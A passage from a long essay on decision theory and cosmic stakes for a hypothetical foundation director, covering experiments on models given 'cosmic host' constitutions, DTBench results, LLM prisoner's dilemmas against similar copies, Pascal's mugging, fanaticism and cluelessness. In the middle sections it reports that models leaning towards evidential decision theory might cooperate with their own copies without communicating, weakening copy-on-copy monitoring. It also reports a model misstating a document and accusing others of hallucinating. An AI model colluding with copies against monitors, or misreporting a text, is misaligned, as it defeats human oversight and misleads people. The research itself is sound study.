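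But the second document also lacked a rule, present in the 90% version, that preventing severe suffering comes before everything else. At least four scenarios were especially sensitive to that rule. In one of them, "Empathy Engine", the cosmic choice came with intense suffering for trillions of simulated agents, and several models that made this choice without a constitution stopped making it when given the 90% version. Four of the 30 scenarios are worth 13 points, so the missing rule could explain the whole gap between 17 and 25. It can't explain why Gemini moved 25 points from its starting point, because Gemini had no such rule at the start either. A better control would be a document of the same length and style whose reasoning made no sense. If Gemini moved just as far with that document in its prompt, the decision theory would not be the cause.

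Gemini 3 Pro's discussions of the 10% constitution with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 give another reason to doubt that Gemini was reading closely. In both runs, it attributed statements to the document that would fit a credence of 90%, and the other two models quoted the real text back to it. In one run, it never accepted the correction and accused them of "hallucinating a more comfortable document".

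The experiment is a useful measure of how far a model's stated choices follow the instructions in its prompt. But a model might follow a bad argument as readily as a good one, so Gemini's answers give the director no reason to think a cosmic host exists or deserves obedience. They also don't show what a model would do with real money or real machines. AI models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions, and may simply share ideas about how this sort of story should go. Training a model on a constitution could also have quite different effects from putting the same text in its prompt.

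The numbers are already out of date, because Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026 and newer models have since replaced the others. Gemini 3 Pro's immediate successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved only 12 points with the 90% constitution but 26 with the purely decision-theoretic one. The second result therefore held in one newer model, but nobody has shown that it holds in current ones.

### Questions about Newcomb's problem

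The researchers also used a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench, that Oesterheld and his co-authors published in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 537 multiple-choice questions in the set. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, such as those on what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 are about the model's own view, such as whether to take one box or two, and have no agreed answer.

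*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* used 81 of these attitude questions. With the 90% constitution in its prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave the answer favoured by evidential decision theory 29 points more often. The shift was 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5's cosmic answers rose by only 4 points, which is consistent with its larger evidential shift, because someone can accept that her choices are evidence about distant agents without thinking she should defer to them. An open model, OLMo 3.1 Instruct, chose cosmic norms more often but moved away from evidential decision theory, so it may have picked up the constitution's theme without its reasoning.

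Some of the attitude questions are poor measures of a model's decision theory. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about a later Claude model, gives an example. An AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave as causal decision theory recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the causal answer, but a convinced evidentialist could easily say it too.

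Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a later test with the same questions. Models that understood the theories better also agreed more with evidential decision theory, as Oesterheld and his co-authors had found. Understanding and agreement both rose when a model had more computing power to think about its answers.

On DTBench, the correlation between understanding and evidential answers was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. If the better arguments were simply winning, we would expect the two companies' models to look more alike. How each company trains its models probably matters too, so the fact that better reasoners seem to favour the theory behind ECL is weaker support for ECL than it might appear.

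The models may be following functional decision theory rather than evidential decision theory. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a decision procedure that other agents may also be running. The two theories usually recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem and similar cases, so answers to most of the questions don't show which one a model is following. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what functional decision theory, or a close relative of it, would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that evidential decision theory would recommend the same answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the recommendations differed, and it followed functional decision theory in 10.

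In one of those cases, a perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for $100 million. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal about you that will cost you $150 million, or you will pay. If you pay after getting the letter, that proves there is no scandal, so you should pay under evidential decision theory. Mythos 5 refused, which is the right choice under both causal and functional decision theory because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a test of models from early 2026, reports a similar pattern, in which the models take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in the lesion case.

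Functional decision theory also supports cooperating with a copy. But it may support less cooperation with aliens, because an alien's choices could correlate with the director's without the two running the same procedure.

### Playing against similar models

A model may agree with a theory without acting on it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

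Many of them treated the score as the probability that the other player would do whatever they did, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Suppose both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. At a similarity of b, cooperating is worth

b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1,

and defecting is worth 0, so cooperation pays if b is above 50%. This is the reasoning behind ECL on a very small scale. The models' written reasoning mostly presented cooperation as the best way to get a high score for themselves, and seldom mentioned the total for both players.

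GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but not at all at 100%, where the argument for cooperating is strongest. Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. If a model accepts a meaningless number as evidence that another agent thinks as it does, it might accept equally weak evidence about an alien. Cooperation also became much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is discouraging for a theory about cooperation among enormous numbers of agents.

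These tendencies matter even if there are no aliens. Anthropic points out that models that lean towards evidential decision theory might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which would make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. The director could fund research on that problem without an opinion about the cosmic host.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin* found that training can change these tendencies in Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model. The researchers had copies of the model play games with the payoffs above, and compared each answer with others from the same batch. If half the batch cooperates, a cooperator gets about 0 on average and a defector about 1, so training rewards defection.

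After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On DTBench, about a third of the answers that had agreed only with evidential decision theory switched to the causal answer. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect using few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary commercial training. But a company that trains its models in games or markets with many AI agents could change how those models reason about distant civilizations without raising the subject.

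## Theorems about tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

In many of the arguments about simulations, distant agents and aliens, an enormous number makes up for a low probability. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, wrote a short dialogue about where this can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10^18. Pascal's expected gain is

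10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have refused by becoming more sceptical as the promises grew. He does this earlier in the dialogue, giving the mugger a one-in-a-thousand chance of repaying a small sum and a much lower chance of repaying a fortune. If his probability always fell at least as fast as the reward rose, no promise could be worth much more than the wallet. But this defence works best against a stranger who can name any number he likes. When the number comes from counting stars, its size is less of a reason to doubt it. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* wants only a free pint, and he argues for it without magic, using plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but real chance that an everyday act will affect it.

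Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives an exact definition of the view that gets Pascal into trouble. Fanaticism is the claim that for every probability ε above zero, and every finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks value has no upper limit has to accept this, since an ε chance of any V above v/ε has a higher expected value than a certain v. The problem is hard because people who reject expected value can't easily avoid this conclusion either.

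### A chain of good trades

Suppose you are about to die, but you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. After n trades, you have a 0.999^n chance of living 10^n years.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
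| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent because it makes the prize ten times larger and takes away only a thousandth of your remaining chance of winning it, but if you accept them all, you will almost certainly die tonight.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use this story to show that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

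- **Recklessness**, their name for what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. The last ticket is better than the first.
- **Timidity.** At some point you may refuse a trade that lowers your chance by a tiny amount, however large the new prize.
- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

If a large enough increase in a prize can always outweigh a slight fall in its probability, you can start with any certain prize and reach any probability above zero in a finite number of steps, each better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the final long shot is better than the certain prize.

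Someone who gives up transitivity can be made to pay repeatedly for nothing. If they prefer each ticket to the one before, but prefer the first ticket to the last, they would pay the devil a little for every trade and then pay him again to get the original ticket back, and the devil could then start over. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the option of giving up transitivity to others, though they accept that their results might reasonably make people take it more seriously.

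### What timidity costs

The natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. Near the limit, ten times as many happy years add almost nothing, so you stop accepting a lower probability in exchange for them. For people who maximize expected value, being timid is equivalent to having such a limit.

The limit has odd effects in less exotic cases. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and would then save 1,000 lives. An improved model would save 10,000, except that 1% of the time it would malfunction and save only 999. The improved model is surely better. The next model would save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctioned. After a thousand such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. On a timid view, this final machine could be no better than the original.

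A bigger difficulty for cosmic arguments is that a limit on value makes the value of what we do depend on what exists elsewhere. If the universe is already full of happy aliens, its total value may be close to the limit, and then ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show a long and happy history, with a remote possibility that an earlier generation forged them to hide a terrible past. The utopians must choose between a plan that helps everyone alive if the records are true and one that helps a few people if they are false. A limit on value could favour the second plan, because a little more good would make much difference only in a world with a terrible past.

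The director of our foundation would be in a similar position. If she put a limit on total value and thought the universe was probably full of flourishing life, she would have to plan mainly for the unlikely case in which it was nearly empty. So her decisions would still depend on cosmic questions with a limit on value, perhaps more than they would without one. She might apply the limit only to the good she does herself, but then the same project would count for more if two foundations split it than if one paid for it all.

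A limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to accept, because an extra year of torture doesn't seem to matter less when a great many people have already suffered.

### What fanaticism costs

Fanatics have trouble with a gamble known as the St Petersburg game. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, you save 2^n lives. The expected number of lives saved is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

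which is infinite, although every possible result is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore give up whatever result she got, however good, for a chance to play again. This conflicts with a very plausible principle: if a prospect is better than every possible result of a gamble, it is better than the gamble. The St Petersburg game is better than each of its own possible results, so by this principle it would be better than itself.

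Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected value. Any fanatic can choose a prize so large that a 50% chance of it is better than some sure good. They can then choose another so large that a 25% chance of it is better than getting the first prize for certain, and so on. A gamble that combines all these chances is better than anything it could pay out.

It may also be difficult to avoid fanaticism just by thinking that it is probably false. Suppose the director is 99% confident that value has a limit and 1% confident that it has none. If she handles this moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value, the overall value she gives to an outcome is roughly

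0.99 × (its value on the limited view) + 0.01 × (its value on the unlimited view).

Because the second term can grow without limit, so can the sum, and she will act like a fanatic. The wager in favour of evidential decision theory has the same structure. She can avoid this by acting on the moral theory she thinks most likely, or she can treat the result as a reason to distrust this way of handling moral uncertainty. The second response seems reasonable, because otherwise a 1% doubt is enough to decide everything.

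### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism is hard to believe. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on malaria nets that will certainly save one life, or donate it to research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. Most people would buy the nets rather than take a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, that their donation to the research would let blissful minds exist forever.

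He thinks we shouldn't trust this reaction, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a fair point, but it also weakens the case for fanaticism. Nobody can picture 10^10,000 years of life, so our feeling that each of the devil's trades is a good one may be no more reliable.

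The philosopher Bradley Monton objected to fanaticism because you only live once. Maximizing expected value works well on average over a great many choices, but a person who backs a few extreme long shots will almost certainly never win. Wilkinson replies that in ethics we care about how the whole world goes, and countless people are making choices, so if they all back good long shots, some will succeed. This reply works well for chances of one in a million. For a chance of one in 10^100, though, more people would have to place such bets than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the reply depends on the cosmos being vast.

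*Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, an online summary of Wilkinson's paper, describes another of his arguments. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to either let an arbitrarily small difference in probability outweigh an astronomical difference in value, or let a ranking change when every value in it is multiplied by the same number. A person who puts a limit on value already accepts the second option, and may not be troubled by it. She would take a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives over saving one, but might refuse if both numbers of lives were 10^50 times larger, because additional lives add less and less value.

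### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Wilkinson considers his last argument the most compelling. It relies on a rule that nearly all decision theorists accept, which is that you should prefer one prospect to another if it stochastically dominates the other. A prospect does this if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. By itself the rule settles few choices. For example, it doesn't settle whether to save one life or take a 1% chance of saving a thousand, because the sure option has the better chance of saving at least one life and the gamble has the better chance of saving at least two.

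Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, found that the rule settles many more choices if we include our uncertainty about everything else. Suppose the director cares about the total number of good lives in the universe. She doesn't know how many there are apart from those she can affect, and all the numbers across a range of a billion seem about equally likely. Choose any target total in that range. Saving one life will get the universe to the target only if it would otherwise fall exactly one life short, which has a chance of one in a billion. Saving a thousand lives will do it if the universe would fall short by any number from one to a thousand. The gamble has a 1% chance of saving a thousand, so its chance of getting the universe to the target is

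0.01 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10 in a billion.

The gamble is ten times as likely to make the difference, and its expected value is also ten times as high. It is better for every target, as long as the probabilities decline slowly at the ends of the range instead of stopping abruptly. So the director should take the gamble, even if she doesn't accept expected value theory.

But suppose the gamble has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. Even if its prize is larger than the whole range, it can't raise the chance of reaching any target by more than one in a trillion. Saving one life for certain raises that chance by one in a billion. The gamble no longer dominates, and on Tarsney's permissive view of risk she may turn it down. This result is appealing because it explains why expected value is a good guide to most grants without obliging anyone to pay a mugger.

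But the boundary depends on how uncertain she is. If her range covers 10^30 lives instead of a billion, saving one life raises the chance of reaching a target by only 10^-30, and the one-in-a-trillion gamble dominates again if its prize is large enough. People who take cosmic hypotheses seriously have very wide ranges, so they can refuse fewer such gambles.

Wilkinson uses this to argue for fanaticism itself. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is no better than some safe option, however large the long shot's prize. But with enough uncertainty about how many people lived good lives in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option can affect, the long shot will dominate, so the director should choose it. If archaeologists told her exactly what had happened there, the long shot would no longer be better, whatever they had found. It seems absurd that she should prefer the long shot now while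 knowing that any discovery would remove her reason for preferring it.

### Russell's reply

One argument for fanaticism relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that fanatics can't use this argument, because they violate the principle themselves. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg games, one with slightly larger prizes. The game with larger prizes dominates the other, so it is better. But whatever finite prize it turns out to give, a fanatic who learns the result would rather have the other game, still unplayed. The principle would then imply that the game with larger prizes was no better to begin with, which contradicts dominance. The principle therefore supports rejecting fanaticism.

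Russell has a similar reply to the complaint that timid views depend too much on distant galaxies. Let W be the St Petersburg game, and let X and Y be lotteries with the same probabilities as W but with every prize one life smaller, so W is better than either. If distant events that we can't affect never matter to a comparison, then W here and W in a distant galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there. But suppose the results of X and Y depend on an extra coin toss. On heads, X saves one life and Y saves one fewer than twice the result of W. On tails, they are the other way round. X and Y each still have the right probabilities, but together they always save exactly as many lives as two copies of W. The two Ws would therefore have to be better than a pair of lotteries that always saves the same number of lives.

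So the principle that distant events never matter can't be right in general, at least if the number of good lives is all that counts. A version restricted to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes is consistent, and it still supports fanaticism. But it is hard to see why distant events should be irrelevant to those prospects but not to others. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent view is very strange.

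Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* replies to Russell that the premises of this kind of argument can be defended. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024) took up the subject in the journal that had published Wilkinson's original defence of fanaticism. For now, the chain of trades looks like the strongest argument for fanaticism, because it doesn't use either of the principles that Russell attacked. It does assume that a big enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it, and Wilkinson admits that a critic might see little harm in rejecting that assumption.

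### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest response to Pascal's problem is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended recent versions. The idea is surprisingly hard to state as a rule, even though it sounds like common sense.

Any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten more happy years is made up of countless tiny chances, one for each exact way those years might go. A rule that ignores every chance below some threshold could therefore ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the two extremes, except to break ties.

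This repairs the rule but leaves an abrupt change at the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives counts for less than a chance just above it of creating one good life. The rule also permits much of what it was supposed to prevent, because a large enough prize at odds of 1.1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold, still beats any sure good.

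Smith argues for ignoring probabilities below some threshold because nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a sensible rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that a sensible rule would then need a margin around the threshold too. If you may ignore chances below ε, you may ignore those below 2ε, then those below 3ε, and eventually all of them. Smith's preferred version also sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

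A fixed threshold can also lead people to pay fees that gain them nothing. Suppose the director ignores chances below one in 10,000. If a coin toss lands heads, she will choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-6,000 chance of saving a billion. Before the toss, the chance of saving the billion is only one in 12,000, so she ignores it and pays a small fee to commit herself to saving the one life. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to one in 6,000. She now wants the gamble and pays a second fee to cancel her commitment, which leaves her where she would have been if she had paid neither fee.

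These results mean that she can't dismiss an argument just by mentioning small probabilities, because there is no settled way to discount them. But they don't show that she should give the mugger her wallet. People can reasonably be surer that paying him is a mistake than they are of any general rule that explains why.

### Infinite stakes

If infinite goods are possible, fanaticism implies a more extreme view, which Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. On this view, any chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite good for certain. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite good to any certain finite good. An infinite good is better than the huge finite one, so she must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite good to the certain finite good.

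Carlsmith imagines a world where everyone is miserable and you can press one of two buttons. The blue button will certainly create a utopia that lasts for trillions of years, while the red one has an inconceivably small chance of creating a utopia that lasts forever. The infinity-obsessed person presses red, and she would still press it if the chance were a trillion times smaller or if doing so also killed a trillion children. Someone who is fanatical only about finite goods can hope never to face such a choice. The infinity-obsessed person can't, because nobody can be quite certain that every religion is false, or that physics will never allow a computer to run forever. And if the universe contains infinitely many people who choose as you do, evidential decision theory makes even an ordinary donation infinitely important.

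Carlsmith doubts that these remote chances of gaining and losing an infinite good could cancel out exactly, and any imbalance would determine what an infinity-obsessed person chooses.

Someone who decides that only infinite goods count would then find that she can't rank them. Imagine an endless line of people. In one world, every fourth person has a good life. In another, every second person does, including everyone who had a good life in the first world. The second world is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody, so it must be better. But both worlds contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many others, so we can pair off everyone in the two worlds, matching good lives with good lives and the rest with the rest. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the two worlds are equally good. She therefore has to reject either the principle that a world is better if it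 is better for some people and worse for nobody, or the principle that it doesn't matter who has which life. Both seem obvious when populations are finite.

Adding up everyone's welfare doesn't help, because the result depends on the order in which you count people. Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of +2 and infinitely many have −1. If you alternate between the two groups, the total grows without limit. If you count three unhappy people for each happy one, it falls without limit. You can fix the order by comparing larger and larger regions of space, the method mentioned earlier in connection with the wager for evidential decision theory. But this method implies that moving an endless row of happy planets an inch closer together would be worth creating any finite number of hellish ones, even though nobody on the happy planets would notice the move. Carlsmith considers several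 other methods and finds each implausible or worse.

Carlsmith, Beckstead and Thomas all suggest that, in practice, the best way to pursue infinite goods may be to help civilization survive and become wiser, which already looks good for finite reasons. This is plausible, but the reasons for doing so would be very odd. The main point of stopping climate change would be that our descendants might find a way to create infinite value, and the suffering it prevented would hardly count. Pursuing infinite value could also conflict with pursuing finite value. Carlsmith notes that an infinite project may not need many galaxies, so someone who cared about infinite value might be less willing to risk a modest but secure future for a small chance of an enormous one. That would favour caution in AI strategy.

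For the director, the failure to rank infinite outcomes matters more than the obsession. If she follows expected value without reservation, she ends up with a theory that can't rank her grants. She has to stop following it at some point or add something to it, and so does anyone who argues that she should move her money because expected value requires it, however strange the conclusion.

### Three probabilities

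People who call cosmic arguments Pascal's muggings often run together three different probabilities. One is the chance that the cosmic hypothesis is true, for example that we live in a simulation. Another is the chance that the inference from the hypothesis to the recommended action is right. The last is the chance that the action will make a difference. The expected value of acting depends on their product, but they can be small for quite different reasons:

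| Argument | Is the hypothesis true? | Is the inference right? | Will one grant make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the mugger | One in 10 quadrillion | Yes, for a fanatic | Yes, if he keeps his word |
| We may be simulated, so help people now | Often put at 20–25% | Disputed | Very likely |
| Distant agents reason as we do, so serve their values too | Fairly likely | Heavily disputed | Unknown |
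| AI may cause a catastrophe, so fund safety research | Perhaps 10% | Likely | Perhaps one in 100,000 |

A threshold on the first probability would rule out the mugger's offer but not the simulation argument, to which some philosophers assign a probability well over 10%. No sensible rule ignores a chance that high, and we routinely insure against far less likely events. The simulation argument also differs from a mugging because it recommends spending more on help that almost certainly works, such as malaria nets, and less on long shots that pay off over billions of years. Someone who dislikes gambling on tiny probabilities has more reason than most people to welcome that recommendation.

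The weak point of the simulation argument is the inference. As we saw, most of the reduction in the value of long-term work depends on the director choosing for all her copies at once, or on SIA. The argument for cooperating with distant agents has a similar weakness. A very large universe is a respectable scientific hypothesis, but the decision theory and the agents' values are in doubt. A threshold for ignoring small probabilities is not much use here, because someone might reasonably be 10% confident in evidential decision theory, which is far above any threshold that anyone would defend. That person needs a view about how to act when unsure which method of reasoning is correct, and in some cases may not be able to give a precise probability at all.

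That leaves the chance of making a difference, where ordinary AI risk work is vulnerable. Suppose, for illustration, that $10 billion of research would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The director's $10 million is a thousandth of that, so her grant has roughly a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the grant pays for fifty researcher-years, each with roughly a one-in-five-million chance.

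If she ignored every act with less than a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, she would approve the grant and advise each of the fifty researchers to find other work. That can't be right, since the grant achieves something only through their work. Under the same rule, she would ignore the benefit of wearing a seatbelt on a short drive, which has well under a one-in-a-million chance of saving her life. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is difficult to find a view that undermines the usual long-term projects without also undermining seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

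The rules that philosophers have defended are less severe than this. They ignore improbable outcomes but still count small changes in the probability of likely ones. In the illustration, the probabilities of catastrophe and survival are both far above any reasonable threshold, so a grant that makes survival slightly more likely still counts in full. The rules do ignore the mugger's reward, because that outcome is itself almost impossible. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities protects us from muggings but doesn't defeat longtermism. That seems right for work on reasonably high risks, provided that a very large future is also reasonably likely.

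Some longtermist claims rely on much smaller probabilities. Russell notes that on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, reducing existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives. The gap between one in five million and one in 10^24 is wide enough that the director could decline to act on the smaller chance and still fund ordinary AI safety work. She couldn't defend the exact threshold she chose, and the problems with thresholds would still arise near it, but few of her real decisions would involve probabilities that close to it.

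Acausal reasoning complicates the use of a threshold that rules out actions too unlikely to make a difference. If a trillion copies of the director each made a grant with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, about ten million of the grants would succeed. A director who thinks she chooses for all her copies can therefore be practically certain that her decision will prevent some catastrophes, so the threshold would never rule out AI safety work, however high she set it. A director who considers only her own grant can't be that certain, and she would have to set any such threshold low enough to allow ordinary work.

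## Theories of choice when consequences cannot be compared

Someone who rejects fanaticism can turn down a project because it has almost no chance of working. That doesn't help the director decide on a project that will probably have enormous effects when she can't tell whether they will be good or bad. Preventing human extinction might be such a project, because it could let our descendants settle other star systems but could also keep out aliens who would have made better use of them.

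Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. You are clueless about two acts if you can't say, without guessing arbitrarily, which has the better total consequences. In some cases, it seems fair to ignore the consequences you can't predict. Helping someone across a road slightly changes the traffic, which changes who meets whom and eventually which tyrants are born, but you have no reason to think that helping is more likely to produce a tyrant than not helping. Hilary Greaves pointed out in 2016 that other cases are harder, because you have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them.

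In 2020, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared donating to buy malaria nets with donating to a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets look far better, but saving lives may also increase the population, which could speed up economic growth or use up resources and destabilize governments. If effects like these make up most of a donation's impact, it's unclear which charity does more good overall.

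### Probabilities without exact values

The chance that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is much harder to name than the chance that a fair coin will land heads. *A note against the maximality rule* (2026) gives the example of someone whose answer to the question about a pause is a range from 45% to 65%, which is called an imprecise probability. She doesn't consider 55% more likely to be right than 46%. If she did, she could take a weighted average and get a single number.

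Suppose a pause would either lower or raise the risk by one unit. If the chance of lowering it is 65%, the expected benefit is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. If the chance is 45%, the expected benefit is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. Under maximality, the usual rule for such cases, she should prefer one act to another only if it does at least as well on every probability she considers reasonable and better on some. Pausing does better than not pausing at 65% and worse at 45%, so she can't rank the two and may choose either.

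This is different from a tie. If pausing and not pausing were exactly equal, an extra benefit of 0.01 would make pausing the right choice. Here the same benefit would only move the range to −0.09 to 0.31, and she still couldn't rank them.

### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, who doubted that ECL should guide our actions, thinks that all our choices are like this once we count consequences everywhere. His argument has three premises:

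1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, you need a reason to expect that an idealized version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act fits a sensible rule of thumb.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no such reason. You shouldn't invent exact expected values, and you shouldn't assume that your best guess settles the matter.
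3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts really is that coarse. There are important possibilities that we have never thought of, and others that we can describe only vaguely.

If all three are true, we are never justified in preferring one act to another because of its total consequences. DiGiovanni doesn't infer that we should do nothing, since doing nothing has unknown consequences too, or that nothing matters, since we still have reasons of other kinds, such as honesty and compassion.

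DiGiovanni argues that we have no good reason to assume the possibilities we haven't thought of cancel out exactly, the way the unborn tyrants do, because discovering one new possibility should change what we expect of the others. We also tend to notice the possibilities that interest us, so the ones we know about are a poor guide to the rest.

He accepts that we can trust our judgment when we understand how something works and have often succeeded in similar cases, as a doctor has with a common illness. We have neither advantage when making choices about the cosmos. Nobody has seen how a decision about settling space turned out, and people who think about such decisions keep finding considerations that reverse their conclusions, as in Bostrom's deliberation ladders.

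Riché's calculation about aliens shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the director accepts his 84%, but considers it reasonable to think that aliens would on average use those resources anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3 times as well as we would. The long-term value of preventing extinction then lies between 58% and minus 9% of the original astronomical estimate. It is hard to imagine what evidence could narrow that range, since we have never observed an alien civilization.

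In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell compares the argument to radical scepticism about whether the external world exists. He thinks it must go wrong somewhere, because he is surer that starting a nuclear war would be bad, all things considered, than that all three premises are true. He also thinks people confuse cluelessness with ordinary difficulty. Someone who can't answer a question need not believe that nobody could ever reach a reasonable answer, and one probability may fit the evidence best even if we have no method for finding it. He suggests starting from the assumption that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects.

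A critic of Chappell's essay imagined an "Anti-Richard" whose best guess is that nuclear war would be good overall, because the survivors would be more careful or because better aliens would replace us. It is unclear why we should trust one guess over the other. We can trust our judgment that jumping off a cliff is dangerous, because evolution selected against those who thought otherwise, but nothing has tested our judgment about the next billion years. This objection seems right about the long run, but nuclear war would be a catastrophe even if we counted only the people it killed, which is probably why Chappell's example is so persuasive.

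The third premise is still a very strong claim because it covers every pair of acts. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, suggests testing it by starting with an idealized button that would certainly cause a catastrophe and adding realistic complications until the comparison becomes arbitrary. He doesn't identify a real choice that survives the test, but DiGiovanni's conclusion requires that no real choice survives it.

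### Leaving out what we can't compare

Most people would still buy the malaria nets and say that the uncertain effects on later centuries shouldn't stop them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) turns this intuition into a theory called bracketing, in which you base your choice only on the consequences you aren't clueless about.

Their example puts invented numbers on Mogensen's case:

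| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if resources last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%. If she buys nets, it could be anything from 30% to 80%. The wish therefore has an expected value of

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

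The nets have an expected value of 15 if the chance stays at 30%, but −60 if it rises to 80%. The effects on future people prevent her from ranking the two donations. When she leaves those people out, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

Kollin and colleagues describe two ways of deciding whom to leave out. In bottom-up bracketing, you consider the beneficiaries one at a time, leave out everyone for whom you can't rank the options, and add up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, you look for the largest groups for which you can rank the options, even if you are clueless about some of their members individually. You then choose the option that those groups favour. If they disagree, you get no recommendation.

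Both methods favour the nets, but they can favour different options. In another of their cases, two plans affect three people, Ann, Ben and Cara. The results depend on a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%.

| Plan | Coin | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
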